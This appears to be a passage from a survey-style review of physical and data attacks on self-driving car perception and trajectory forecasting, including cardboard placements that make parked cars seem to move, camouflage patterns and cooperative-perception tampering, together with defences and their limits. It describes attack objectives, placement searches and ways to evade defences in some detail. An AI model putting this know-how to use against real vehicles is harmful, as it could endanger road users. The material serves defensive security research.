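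Error in normal traffic matters most in practice, because a car makes forecasts all day and may never meet an attacker. Twenty runs per forecast also take computing time, although the researchers consider the amount small. A map seems a better first step, because it made Trajectron++ more accurate both in normal traffic and under attack, and many self-driving cars already have one.

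## Can a false LiDAR reading make a parked car seem about to pull out?

Most people could not drive precisely enough to follow a computed path past a self-driving car, so Lou and colleagues used a parked car instead. They put a few ordinary objects around it, which made the LiDAR detector draw the car's bounding box slightly out of place. The forecaster treated the error as movement and predicted that the car was about to pull out.

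### When a wrong position looks like motion

A false LiDAR reading can make a parked car appear to move if it changes the car's detected position from one frame to the next. For example, the detector might place the car correctly in one frame and half a metre too far into the road in the next. The constant-velocity forecaster extends that apparent movement into the future, which can put the car in the next lane. If the position is wrong by the same half metre in every frame, the car still appears parked and the forecast shifts by only half a metre.

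Stationary objects can cause an error that changes over time because the self-driving car is moving. From each new position, its LiDAR beams hit the objects and the parked car in different places, and the detector draws a slightly different box. To find the possible errors, Lou and colleagues sampled 500 object placements around a parked car in each of 100 nuScenes scenes. The box mostly moved by less than 1 m along each axis. The heading errors fell into separate clusters, and in some clusters the detected car faced almost backwards.

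A false forecast that a parked car will move is harmless if the predicted path leads away from the attacked car. In a first trial with a real car, Lou and colleagues put two pieces of cardboard at random places around a parked car. The system predicted that the parked car would move, but not towards the test car. The researchers then searched by trial and error for places that made the predicted path cross the test car's path, and the planner selected sudden braking. The same arrangement was no longer a threat when the test car approached at a higher speed.

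### Why the latest frame matters most

An attacker would prefer not to falsify every past position the forecaster receives. Lou and colleagues altered one of five frames at a time, added random noise to the others, and measured how close the parked car's forecast path came to the victim's planned path. The table gives the average distance between the two paths in metres.

| Frame altered | Trajectron++ | AgentFormer |
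|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Four steps before the latest | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Three steps before | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Two steps before | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| One step before | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Latest | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Trajectron++ processes the frames in order and relies mostly on the end of the sequence. Its results resemble those of the constant-velocity forecaster, which uses only the last two positions. AgentFormer instead measures every position relative to the latest one, so an error in the latest frame displaces the whole track.

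This simplifies the attack, because the attacker can pick one spot on the road, the attack point, and arrange the objects to cause the worst error when the victim gets there. The view from that spot is the same at any speed. A faster car records the earlier frames from farther away, but those frames affect the forecast much less.

### Choosing the error before the placement

Lou and colleagues first look for a harmful error in the parked car's latest position and heading, and then for a placement that causes it. An attacker could instead try many placements and keep the most harmful one, but would have to run each one through the detector, tracker, forecaster and planner.

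The error δ consists of two shifts in position and one change of heading. The first search solves

minimise over δ: mean over speeds v of ( ‖Yᵛ − Pᵛ‖ + ‖δ − δ*‖ )

Yᵛ is the parked car's forecast path when the victim arrives at speed v, and Pᵛ is the victim's planned path, so the first term pulls the forecast towards the plan. In the second term, δ* is the closest error that any of the sampled placements caused, so this term steers the search away from errors that no object could produce. Averaging over speeds is a form of expectation over transformation. The search uses projected gradient descent and keeps only errors that would make the outlines of the two cars overlap.

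The second search compares each harmful error with the sampled placements:

cost = Σ wᵢ · |δᵢ(placement) − δᵢ| (summed over the two shifts and the heading)

Suppose the attacker wants to shift the box 0.6 m towards the road and 0.4 m forward, and turn it by 0.3 radians. With equal weights wᵢ, a placement that causes errors of 0.5 m, 0.1 m and 0.3 radians has a total difference of 0.4 from these targets. A placement that causes errors of 0.6 m, 0.5 m and 0.5 radians is a closer match, with a total difference of 0.3. The method then tries small changes to the best placements.

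The attacker needs copies of the victim's detector, tracker and forecaster, and must first drive past the parked car with a LiDAR to collect data. After that, the attack requires no equipment and no live access to the victim's sensors.

### Results on recorded drives

Lou and colleagues tested the method on 100 nuScenes scenes in which the recording car approaches a parked vehicle. They added small clusters of points to represent three objects, then ran the scans through PIXOR, a tracker, Trajectron++ and a planner. Their main measure is the share of forecasts in which the parked car crosses the victim's originally planned path. They call this the collision rate, but the parked car never moves and the victim can still change course.

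With up to 2,000 trial placements per attack, 63% of the forecasts crossed the victim's plan, and the plan moved by an average of 2.2 m in response. With 100 trials, 40% of the forecasts crossed the plan. The method did better with 400 trials than random sampling did with 2,000.

At that smaller budget, Lou and colleagues also examined how the victim's plan changed in 400 cases (the 100 scenes at four speeds each). They classified more than half of the new plans as sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change, but the threshold for "sudden" is low. A plan counts as sudden braking if it falls more than 2 m behind the original, which requires only a gentle deceleration of 0.44 m/s² if the plan covers three seconds.

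Some of the simulated placements would also be hard to set up on a street. The search could place objects within a 4 m wide space above the parked car, so an object might have to hang in the air beside the roof. The tests used only one detector, PIXOR, which is old.

The attack partly transferred to another forecaster. Placements computed for Trajectron++ caused up to 31% of AgentFormer's forecasts to cross the victim's plan. This is about half of the best result on Trajectron++, but the transfer test allowed at most 500 trial placements instead of 2,000, so the change of forecaster may not explain the whole difference. The test changed only the forecaster, so an attacker would still need to know the detector.

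### Twenty runs past a parked car

For the physical test, Lou and colleagues put two pieces of cardboard near a parked car and drove past with a 32-beam LiDAR. They computed the placements from data collected at 5 km/h and tested them at 5 and 10 km/h. A run counted as successful if the victim's planned path moved by more than 1 m on average. The table shows the number of successful runs.

| Placement of the cardboard | 5 km/h | 10 km/h |
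|---|---|---|
| Computed, parked car on the left | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Computed, parked car on the right | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Best of many random samples, parked car on the left | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The computed placements worked in 18 of 20 runs. Cardboard at random places never worked in five runs on each side, which is good evidence that placement matters. The advantage over the best random samples is much less certain. On the left side, the computed placements worked in nine of ten runs and the best random samples in six of ten, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if all 20 runs were independent, 18 successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

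The driving software processed the recordings afterwards, so the test car never braked for the false forecast. The speeds were also low, and a sudden stop from 10 km/h poses little danger to the people inside or the traffic behind. The experiment shows that cardboard can corrupt a forecast made from real LiDAR data, but not that it can cause a dangerous manoeuvre in traffic.

Small changes in position weakened the attack. When the researchers moved each piece of cardboard by 0.1 m, success fell from five runs out of five to three. At 0.3 m, it fell to one. PIXOR's cells are about 0.1 m wide, so a larger shift moves many of the cardboard's points into different cells. All five runs still succeeded when the researchers turned the cardboard by up to 30 degrees. When the victim car drove 1 m to the left or right of its expected line, the attack worked in two and three runs out of five, respectively.

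Higher speeds create another difficulty because the car moves farther between LiDAR scans. The test car's LiDAR completed ten scans a second, so the car moved only 14 cm between scans at 5 km/h and 28 cm at 10 km/h. At 50 km/h, a car moves 1.4 m, so the scan nearest to the attack point could be up to 0.7 m away from it, even if the car stays exactly on its line.

The attack also weakens once the car passes the attack point, because the false frame is then one of the earlier frames, which matter less. Lou and colleagues note that a car that brakes suddenly at the attack point may resume normal driving in the next few frames.

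The test car used only LiDAR to detect other vehicles. Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude in their survey of sensor attacks that this kind of error reaches the planner only if it is fairly precise and the car gives LiDAR the most weight when combining sensor data.

### Spreading the error over several frames

Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make the effect last. They argue that software can easily filter out an error in a single frame, and that such an error has little effect before the car reaches the attack point. Their method therefore falsifies five frames in a row.

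Every frame is the latest one at some moment. The method starts at the attack point and finds the most harmful error for that frame, then steps back one frame and repeats the search as if the car were making its forecast there. The five errors together form the target. A second search looks for one fixed arrangement of objects that comes close to all five as the car drives past. It minimises

L = 0.4 · L_pose + 0.4 · L_heading + 0.2 · L_shape

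L_pose measures how far the errors caused by the objects are from the target errors, and L_heading compares their directions. L_shape compares the two sequences of errors as whole curves, allowing for small differences in timing. The search uses particle swarm optimisation, which others used to find misleading driving paths. It treats each object as a single point so that the result doesn't depend on the object's exact size or angle.

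Yu and colleagues compared their method with Lou's on 50 nuScenes scenes, using the same detector, tracker, forecaster and planner. At the attack point, 64% of forecasts crossed the victim's plan with Yu's method, compared with 42% with Lou's and 27% with random sampling. Over four time steps ending at the attack point, Yu's method averaged 53% and Lou's 26%. The test covers only the approach, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts after the car passes the attack point, which was the weakness Lou and colleagues described.

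The most useful comparison is for victim cars that miss the attack point. Yu and colleagues moved the victim forward, backward, left and right of that point and averaged the results. The table shows the share of forecasts that crossed the victim's planned path.

| Distance from the attack point | Lou and colleagues' method | Yu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 42% | 64% |
| 0.1 m | 48% | 72% |
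| 0.2 m | 32% | 64% |
| 0.4 m | 20% | 66% |
| 0.6 m | 18% | 50% |
| 0.8 m | 18% | 56% |
| 1 m | 12% | 62% |

At 50 km/h, where the nearest scan can be 0.7 m away, Lou's method would succeed in about 18% of such cases and the newer one in more than half. With an offset of 0.1 m, the average distance between the two paths in Lou's method grew by 3 m, but the share of forecasts that crossed the plan rose slightly. Yu and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they write that this offset makes the method ineffective.

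It is less clear that spreading the error over several frames explains the improvement. When Yu and colleagues kept the five-frame target but used Lou's way of matching placements, only 34% of the forecasts crossed the plan, fewer than with Lou's complete method, so the better search contributed a lot. With 50 scenes, the results also vary considerably. The new method scored 64% when the search used 10 candidate arrangements at a time, 44% with 15 and 68% with 20. Random placement did just as well with five times as many trials, reaching 70% when the attacker chose the closest match among 5,000 arrangements.

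The attack's resistance to filtering is also unproven. Yu and colleagues infer it from the forecasts, which are smooth and resemble normal driving, but they did not test a filter. A filter or consistency check would usually examine the measured positions rather than the forecast. Yu and colleagues describe the attack's errors in successive frames as uncorrelated, which suggests that the parked car's measured position jumps about.

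The newer method doesn't transfer better by the main measure either. On AgentFormer, 26% of its forecasts crossed the victim's plan, compared with 28% for Lou's method, although it changed the victim's plan slightly more. These results all come from recorded drives with simulated objects. Yu and colleagues report no physical test, so Lou's 20 runs are still the better evidence that the attack works on a real LiDAR.

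### Checking for impossible turns

A car cannot turn on the spot, but a false box can. Lou and colleagues used this difference for a defence that compares each change of heading with the largest one a real car could make:

Δh_max = v · Δt · tan(θ_max) / L

Here v is the car's speed, Δt the time between frames, θ_max the largest steering angle and L the distance between the front and rear wheels. Lou and colleagues set L to 2.5 m and θ_max to 1 radian. A car that appears to move at 1 m/s can then turn by at most 0.31 radians, or 18 degrees, in half a second. If the detector suddenly reports that the car is facing backwards, the 180-degree change is about ten times that limit.

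The check flags a scene if at least two frames break the limit, and replaces the suspicious states with ones calculated from earlier frames. It flagged 178 of 400 attacked scenes. Forecasts crossed the victim's plan in 25% of the 400 scenes, down from 40%.

The check misses attacks that shift the box without turning it much, and an attacker who knows about the check could choose such errors. The steering limit is also loose, since one radian (57 degrees) is more than the front wheels of an ordinary car can turn. A stricter limit might catch more attacks, but it could also flag a detector's ordinary heading errors. Lou and colleagues do not report how often the check flags scenes without an attack, so its practical value is uncertain.

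They also tried three existing defences. One, PercepGuard, checks whether an object's bounding boxes change over time in a way that fits its type, so it should flag a supposed pedestrian that moves like a car. It flagged only 4 of the 400 attacked scenes, which is unsurprising because the attack makes a car look like a moving car. The other two change the networks instead of looking for an attack.

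| Defence | Forecasts that cross the plan | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – |
| Heading check with corrected states | 25% | Misses more than half of attacked scenes |
| Forecaster retrained on attacked tracks | 35% | Final error in normal traffic rises from 2.18 to 2.22 m |
| Random changes inside the perception network, five runs | 18% | Much more computing per scan |

Random changes inside the perception network worked best as a defence because they disturb the link between a placement and the box error it is supposed to cause. Lou and colleagues consider the computation this requires a problem for a car that must react in real time. They tested the defence only against attacks computed without it. An attacker could average over the random changes, just as the attack averages over the victim's speed.

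### A painted vehicle that seems to drift

The same chain of errors can start with a camera. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a fixed pattern for the body of a vehicle. As a self-driving car approaches, its viewing angle changes, and its camera-based detector places the vehicle's bounding box a little farther from the true position in each frame. The vehicle then seems to drift into the car's path.

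Most physical attacks on cameras try to work equally well from every angle. This one needs the effect to change with the angle, because a constant error would look like a vehicle that keeps its distance. If dₖ is the shift of the box in frame k towards the self-driving car's path, the pattern maximises

Σ dₖ − λ · Σ (dₖ₊₁ − dₖ − s)²

The first sum rewards large shifts over three frames. The second penalises shifts that don't grow by about the same step s each frame. In one example, the shifts were 0.31, 0.63 and 0.91 m. If the frames are half a second apart, the parked car seems to move sideways at about 0.6 m/s. Its forecast path came within 0.18 m of the victim's original plan, and the victim's planner braked hard.

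Ju and colleagues tested three camera-based detectors on nuScenes, together with two sets of tracking, forecasting and planning software. An attack counted as successful if the planner braked at 3 m/s² or more within the three frames. In the most realistic test, they optimised a pattern on four fifths of the scenes with a particular type of vehicle and tested it on the rest. The average success rates were 55.3% with one set of software and 62.2% with the other.

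The highest reported rate, 87.5%, is much weaker evidence. It comes from eight scenes with a van ahead on the right, seven of which ended in hard braking, and the researchers tested the pattern on the same scenes they had used to optimise it. The average across all ten groups of scenes tested this way was 75.6%.

Another experiment shows that the steady growth of the error matters. For one detector, removing the second sum from the objective reduced the final shift from 0.68 to 0.51 m. The success rates fell more sharply, from 57.5% to 26.7% with one set of software and from 65.0% to 41.7% with the other. Without the first sum, the final shift was only 0.12 m, but the planner still braked hard in 15.8% and 23.3% of cases, so some of the braking may require very little drift.

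The pattern hardly transferred between detectors. The final shift was between 0.43 and 0.68 m on the detector for which the researchers had optimised it, but never more than 0.13 m on the other two. An attacker would therefore need to know which detector the victim uses, and would also need a forecaster and a planner to decide which way to push the box.

Ju and colleagues added the pattern digitally to recorded camera images rather than painting a real vehicle. On a real vehicle, dirt, glare and printing errors could all change how the pattern looks. Lou's cardboard was tested with a real sensor, but at much lower speeds than those of many cars in nuScenes. Both attacks exploit the same weakness in the later software, which cannot easily distinguish a steadily growing position error from real movement.

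### False positions from another vehicle

Some experimental systems let vehicles share what their sensors detect, so one car can help another see around an obstacle. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) attacked this exchange in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*. One participating vehicle sends altered data that shifts the apparent position of a third vehicle by no more than about 0.5 m per frame. The shifts add up over time and look like a lane change.

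With this limit, the third vehicle's forecast path deviated by up to 10 m on average. In 25% to 50% of cases, the path entered a zone around the victim that the researchers define as dangerous. They also tested the attack in the CARLA simulator, where the victim's reactions affected what happened next. The false lane change caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios. The opposite attack, which made an approaching vehicle seem to move away, increased the risk of a collision in 40%.

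Five existing defences detected fewer than 13% of the attacks, because they look for larger disagreements between vehicles. A false box shifted by half a metre still overlaps most of the real one. Placed objects also cause only small box errors, so they are hard to detect for the same reason. But the tested attack requires control of a vehicle in the network and knowledge of the shared perception software, which makes it a form of data tampering. It shows that small position errors can change a car's driving in a closed loop, but not that cardboard can produce those errors reliably enough.

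### A wrong forecast on a real road

Unusual headings have caused forecasting errors in public traffic without an attacker. Waymo (2024) reported that two of its cars, a few minutes apart, hit the same pickup truck while a tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle. Neither car carried passengers, nobody was injured and the damage was minor.

The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes how Waymo's software incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion. The pickup's rearmost axle was steered to one side, so it stayed at an angle to the tow truck rather than directly behind it. Waymo began installing a correction across its fleet on December 20, 2023.

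The pickup really was at an odd angle, whereas Lou and colleagues' cardboard only made a parked car appear to be at one. But the incident shows that a wrong forecast can lead to a collision on a real road, and that cars with the same software can repeat the mistake. It also complicates the defence, because a check that rejected any heading that didn't match the vehicle's direction of travel would have rejected the pickup's true heading. Lou's check looks only for sudden turns, so it would probably have accepted the pickup's steady angle, but it would not have corrected the forecast.

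## Do better detectors, memory and extra sensors protect the car?

Most of the defences described so far work against one kind of attack, such as a phantom in a mirror or a parked car that seems to turn on the spot. Ordinary improvements, including more accurate detectors, memory of earlier scans and cameras that check the LiDAR, might protect against a wider range. ATLAS, the benchmark that adds simulated attacks to recorded Waymo drives, compares nine detectors under the same conditions. Its results, published in June 2026, suggest that more accurate detectors are harder to blind but easier to fool with phantoms.

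### How ATLAS simulates the attacks

Zhang, Panse and colleagues started with 195 drives of about 20 seconds each. They made twelve attacked versions of each drive, six with phantoms and six with missing points, for a total of more than 460,000 scans. In every version, 32 clean scans alternate with 32 attacked scans, so each attack lasts about 3.2 seconds.

A program creates each phantom by copying the LiDAR points of a real vehicle from elsewhere in the Waymo data and placing them 15 to 20 m ahead of the car, up to 3 m to either side. The phantom has 100 to 200, 300 to 500 or 500 to 1,000 points. In three versions, it keeps a constant distance from the car, as if the attacker were driving alongside. In the other three, it stays in one spot on the road, like a parked vehicle, and the car reaches the chosen distance from it at the end of the attack.

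The program then applies ATLAS's occlusion rules to each beam. A false point between two real returns hides only the farther one.

To simulate a removal attack, the program follows a real vehicle and deletes points from a sector 16 degrees tall and 10 to 60 degrees wide. Based on Sato and colleagues' laser measurements, it deletes all the points in a 20-degree sector and 90% of those in a 60-degree sector. The simulated laser sometimes fails to fire, as the real one did, but the success rates count only the scans in which it fired, so they overstate how often a complete attack would hide a vehicle.

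### Harder to blind, easier to fool

The table shows results for the largest phantoms that stay at one spot and for the 60-degree removal sector. Accuracy is the detector's mean average precision on Waymo data without an attack.

| Detector | Data used | Accuracy | Phantoms detected | Real vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 scan | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet | 1 scan and cameras | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
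| PHiM | 1 scan, in sectors | 68.7 | 33% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 scan | 69.9 | 34% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 scan | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 scans | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF-4f | 4 scans | 74.7 | 46% | 53% |
| MSF-8f | 8 scans | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 1 scan and boxes from 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Zhang, Panse and colleagues conclude that stronger detectors cope better with removal attacks but are more vulnerable to injection attacks. However, using several scans seems to matter more than accuracy. DSVT is almost as accurate as MSF-8f, but it detected 37% of the phantoms, while MSF-8f detected 54%. The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of CenterPoint. The four-scan version missed fewer real vehicles than the one-scan version (59% compared with 77%) but detected more phantoms (45% compared with 32%). The nine detectors are also not all independent, since MSF and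 PTT both start from the boxes that CenterPoint-4f proposes.

The scoring rule may exaggerate the pattern, because both success rates depend on ATLAS's 70% threshold for box overlap. A detector that draws more precise boxes will appear easier to fool with phantoms and harder to blind, even if it detects the same objects. Repeating the test with a lower threshold would show how much of the difference comes from the scoring rule.

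Memory helped very little when the attack removed every point. In the 20-degree sector, all nine detectors missed between 94% and 100% of the vehicles. They did better in the 60-degree sector because the attack left a few points there.

Ordinary accuracy scores would hardly reveal the problem with phantoms. In the setting where MSF-8f detected more than half of the phantoms, its accuracy fell only from 74.4 to 74.1. Raising the confidence threshold would not remove all the phantoms, because for most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of those detected had a confidence above 0.7.

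The tracker could widen the gap between CenterPoint's 32% and MSF-8f's 54%. If it required three detections in five scans, it would accept a phantom 19% of the time at CenterPoint's rate and 57% of the time at MSF-8f's, again assuming that detections are independent.

### Two possible causes

One explanation is that detectors rely too heavily on the latest scan. In a 40-degree removal attack, CenterPoint-4f missed about 47% of the vehicles after one attacked scan and about 90% once all four scans in its memory were affected. One clean scan then cut the miss rate to about 15%, although the other three scans still lacked the vehicles' points. PTT's miss rate fell from about 85% to 10% after one clean scan, with 31 attacked scans still in its history.

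This helps the car recover quickly when a laser stops firing, but it also lets a phantom in the latest scan enter the memory with little checking, and later scans can then reinforce it. These detectors mainly use their memory to refine what the latest scan shows, so they fail to flag a car as suspicious when it suddenly appears where earlier scans showed open road.

The other explanation is how detectors are trained. Many developers copy objects from one recorded scene and paste them into another to give the detector more examples. A pasted car may stand behind a wall or block the wrong beams, but the detector is still trained to find it. It can therefore learn to accept any car-like group of points, even one that doesn't fit the rest of the scan.

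ATLAS makes its phantoms in nearly the same way, although it removes points hidden from the sensor. Its results may therefore overstate the threat from a laser, which places points less accurately. If all nine detectors were trained on pasted objects, that training alone cannot explain the differences between them. The most direct test would be to retrain a detector without pasted objects and attack it again.

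Zhang, Panse and colleagues instead tested a memory module called Latent Occupancy Tracking. Before the detector looks for objects, the module estimates which parts of the scene contain something. It predicts each sector of a scan from the sectors before it and averages the prediction with the sensor's data:

X_final = ½ · X_current + ½ · X_forecast

If an attacker erases the points from a place where the module predicts a score of 0.8, the average is 0.4, so some sign of the object remains. A phantom with a score of 0.9 where the module predicts 0.1 still gets an average of 0.5.

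They added the module to PHiM and trained both versions on a twentieth of the Waymo data. With a 60-degree sector, the module reduced the share of missed vehicles from 87% to 82%, but at 20 degrees it made no real difference. Phantoms succeeded slightly more often with the module in five of the six injection settings, and the average increase across all six was 2.4 percentage points. The module stores only parts of the current scan, so errors that build up from scan to scan cannot explain the increase. The researchers take this as support for the training-based explanation.

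That support is weak because the changes are small. The module also raised accuracy from 49.0 to 54.3 when there was no attack, so the gain against removal may just come from a better detector. No hardware test has yet confirmed the ranking of the nine detectors, and Zhang, Panse and colleagues call for one.

### When a camera exposes the attack

A camera can show that the road is empty where the LiDAR reports a car, or that a car is present where the LiDAR reports nothing. Whether this protects the vehicle depends on how its software combines data from the two sensors.

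In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector and the software compares their boxes. Khan and colleagues describe a rule that projects the LiDAR box b_L onto the image and matches it with a camera box b_C if

IoU(Proj(b_L), b_C) > τ

where IoU is the overlap and τ the minimum required. The software then has to decide what to do with boxes that have no match.

Suppose one attack makes the LiDAR detector miss a car 90% of the time, while the camera misses it 10% of the time. Another makes the LiDAR detector report a phantom 50% of the time, and the camera makes the same mistake 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the two simplest rules give very different results:

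| Rule | Real car missed | Phantom accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an object if either sensor reports it | 9% | 50.5% |
| Accept an object only if both report it | 91% | 0.5% |

Neither rule protects against both attacks. Shadow Hack's empty patch of road fooled a system that used the first rule, even though the camera detected no car. Software could instead slow the vehicle whenever the sensors' results conflict, but ordinary sensor errors would then slow it too.

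### When fusion passes the error on

Early fusion combines sensor data before the detector detects objects, so there may be no separate camera result to compare with the LiDAR data. LoGoNet, the fusion detector in the ATLAS test, works largely this way. It received unaltered camera images but still missed every vehicle in the 20-degree removal test. Against the largest stationary phantoms, it did no better than DSVT, which uses only LiDAR.

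LoGoNet's design helps explain this. It adds image features only where the LiDAR has points, and it does not check whether the two sensors agree. If a car has lost all its points, LoGoNet has no points to which it can add the car's image features. A different fusion detector might do better, so this result is weak evidence about cars that compare the sensors explicitly.

Fusion can also fail when one sensor's data arrives late. Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by one second in a nuScenes scene, and the fusion detector BEVFusion missed a vehicle 10 m ahead. This was a single scene with a long delay, so it shows only that the failure is possible. But an attacker who could slow the processing of one sensor's data would not need to place any points precisely.

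Attackers can also target both sensors together, as with the altered traffic cone. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes using a laser to add false LiDAR points at a chosen position and a projector to make an object appear at the matching place in the camera image. An early-fusion system would then project the points onto the image, pick up the false visual features there and combine both into one convincing phantom. The paper assumes that the attacker can create a perfect illusion for both sensors at once, which is the hardest part.

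Khan and colleagues tried a similar idea in software. They added a pedestrian's image and a matching group of LiDAR points to a KITTI scene, and the detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74. It gave a real car in the same scene only 0.43. They describe the detector as a fusion version of PointPillars, but elsewhere in their survey they list PointPillars as a LiDAR-only detector. If they used the standard version, the added image had no effect and the result doesn't apply to fusion.

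They also list reasons the real attack would be harder. Car cameras have filters that block much of the infrared light, a strong beam can overload the image sensor, and the two false signals must arrive within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other.

Two surveys suggest that researchers recommend fusion more often than they test it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested against a system with sensor fusion. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies, of which seven attacked fusion systems and only four of those manipulated several sensors in a coordinated way. Sixteen of the 48 studies proposed defences that rely on several sensors, often without evidence that fusion would stop the attack. Only 15 included any real-world tests. A high success rate against a LiDAR detector is therefore a poor guide to what would happen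 in a car with cameras and radar, but it would also be wrong to assume that fusion solves the problem.

### Comparing a scan with the ones before it

Software can also check the point cloud itself. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) introduced a check based on how objects move from scan to scan. Earlier defences examined one scan at a time, so they could not detect that an object had jumped or suddenly appeared.

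*ADoPT* (2023) applies the idea to individual points. It estimates the scene flow, which is the movement of each point between scans, and uses it to predict the next scan from earlier ones. It then flags points that do not match the prediction. For example, if a car drives at 10 m/s towards a parked van, the van's points should come 1 m closer in a tenth of a second. A phantom that comes 1.35 m closer is 35 cm out of place, about the typical shift that Sato and colleagues measured in their laser patterns.

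*ADoPT* targets two kinds of phantom. Those with up to 200 points fooled a detector 96% to 97% of the time, while sparser ones with up to 64 points succeeded less than 21% of the time. Sun and colleagues had measured success rates above 80% with about as many points as the sparser phantoms, so the threat from sparse phantoms depends heavily on the test.

A temporal check is less useful when a phantom moves as a real object would. That may be why ADoPT missed every phantom in the MirrorGuard tests, since the points of a mirror image can stay consistent from scan to scan. A temporal check could also reject a real object, such as a child who runs out from behind a van, because it has no points in earlier scans. To avoid this, the software would need to check whether the car had a clear view of that spot a moment before.

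Some driving software already contains simpler filters. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that Apollo smooths the paths of road users before it forecasts them, and may make no forecast for an object that moves too slowly. They conclude that Apollo would forecast no movement for the parked car in Lou and colleagues' cardboard attack. Apollo also uses its vulnerable neural forecaster only when another road user is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, it relies mainly on the lanes. Researchers who connect a detector, tracker and forecaster themselves can therefore overstate the danger to a complete system. But a filter that ignores slow movement could delay the forecast for a car that really is pulling out.

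### Removing an attacker's points

Objects placed on or around a car can hide it from the detector, but the car's own points usually remain in the scan. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, try to recover the car by deleting the other points. They presented the defence at the CCS security conference, then in a poster at NDSS 2026.

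The software removes the road surface from the scan and groups the remaining points ahead of the car. If the detector has not drawn a box around the group that looks most like a vehicle, a generative network estimates the surface of the vehicle those points may belong to. The network outputs 512 surface points if the group has more than 256 points. If the group has fewer, it outputs only 128, because a detailed estimate from sparse data often contains mistakes.

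For each point pᵢ in the group, the software then calculates the squared distance to the nearest point pⱼ on the estimated surface:

dᵢ = minⱼ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖²

The software deletes the point if dᵢ exceeds a threshold T. Training gave T = 0.08, so if the coordinates are in metres, the software deletes points more than 28 cm from the estimated surface. The detector then processes the cleaned scan.

Estimating the vehicle is easier than recognising the attacker's objects, because vehicles vary much less in shape. The method also never passes the generated surface to the detector, so it is less likely to create a false obstacle than diffusion-based purification, which replaces the scan with generated points.

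Training adjusts the network and the threshold in turn. A hard cut-off has no useful gradient, so training replaces it with a smooth score,

cᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ(dᵢ − T)))

which is near 0 for points close to the surface and near 1 for points far from it. The constant μ sets how sharply the score changes. The loss penalises wrongly classified points, and differences in position and curvature between the estimated surface and the real one.

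### Detection rate, delay and false alarms

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested four attacks on KITTI scans, including the rooftop shapes of Tu and colleagues and the ornaments rebuilt by AE-Morpher. They chose scans in which the attack had made the detector PIXOR miss a car 10 to 50 m away. With the defence, PIXOR found the car in 88.3% to 95.0% of these scans, depending on the attack and the distance.

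The next table compares the defence with three others on the remaining two attacks. In one, the attacker places billboards around the car. In the other, a backdoor attack, the attacker alters the training data so that the detector later misses any car carrying a certain object.

| Defence | Car found despite billboards | Car found despite backdoor | Time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative removal | 93.3% | 91.7% | 0.06 s |
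| Search for the added points | 80.0% to 86.7% | 75.0% to 81.6% | 2.1 to 3.2 s |
| Search for shadows | 83.3% | 83.3% | 17 to 18 s |
| Smoothing the scan | 11.7% | 4.0% | 0.3 s |

Generative removal's clearest advantage is speed. At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.8 m while generative removal and the detector process a scan, but 29 to 44 m during the search for added points. On a smaller computer designed for machines such as cars, the complete process took 0.12 seconds with PIXOR and 0.09 seconds with PointPillars. If the sensor produced a scan every 0.1 seconds, the computer would gradually fall behind or have to skip scans with PIXOR, although Zhang, Liu and colleagues call both results real-time.

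The defence also worked against attacks it hadn't been trained on. When the researchers trained it on two of the attacks and tested it on the other two, it found the car in 86.7% to 91.7% of scans. When they trained it only on random groups of points, its detection rate against billboards ranged from 71.6% to 90.0% and was lowest at 40 to 50 m.

In physical tests, a vehicle with a 32-beam LiDAR approached a parked saloon car with cardboard around it or an exercise ball on top. The software found the hidden car in 86.7% to 93.3% of the scans, which were again chosen from those in which the attack had worked. After extra training on SUVs and vans, the rate was 93.3% for an SUV but only 80.0% for a van. When the target car drove at 25 or 40 km/h, the rates were between 87.5% and 91.1%. Each figure for a parked vehicle comes from only 30 scans, so small differences mean little.

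False alarms were rare in the CARLA simulator. As a car approached roadside objects at 25 km/h, the defence reported a bus shelter as a vehicle in 2.1% of scans, a billboard in 1.3%, a traffic barricade in 1.1% and a traffic drum in none. At ten scans a second, the shelter would produce a false vehicle about every five seconds while it was in view. A tracker would probably reject such isolated errors. But four kinds of object on simulated streets are too few to predict how often the defence would cause needless braking in a city.

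### An attacker who knows the defence

Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not test their defence against an attacker who designs objects specifically to defeat it. In the closest test, they placed the billboards between the two vehicles, blocking part of the target car. The defence still found the car in 86.7% of scans, but the attacker had chosen the positions without taking the defence into account.

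The design suggests that an attacker could evade the defence by placing the added objects within 28 cm of the car's surface, where the software would keep their points, or by adding enough clutter that the group no longer looks like a vehicle. Ada3Diff, the diffusion-based defence for single objects, lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the attacker's calculation took it into account, so results for defences that haven't been tested this way are likely to be optimistic.

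The software starts only when the detector finds nothing at the position of a vehicle-like group of points. It would probably ignore a phantom or a parked car whose box is slightly out of place, because the detector reports both. It also could not recover a car whose points a laser had completely erased, because it relies on those points.
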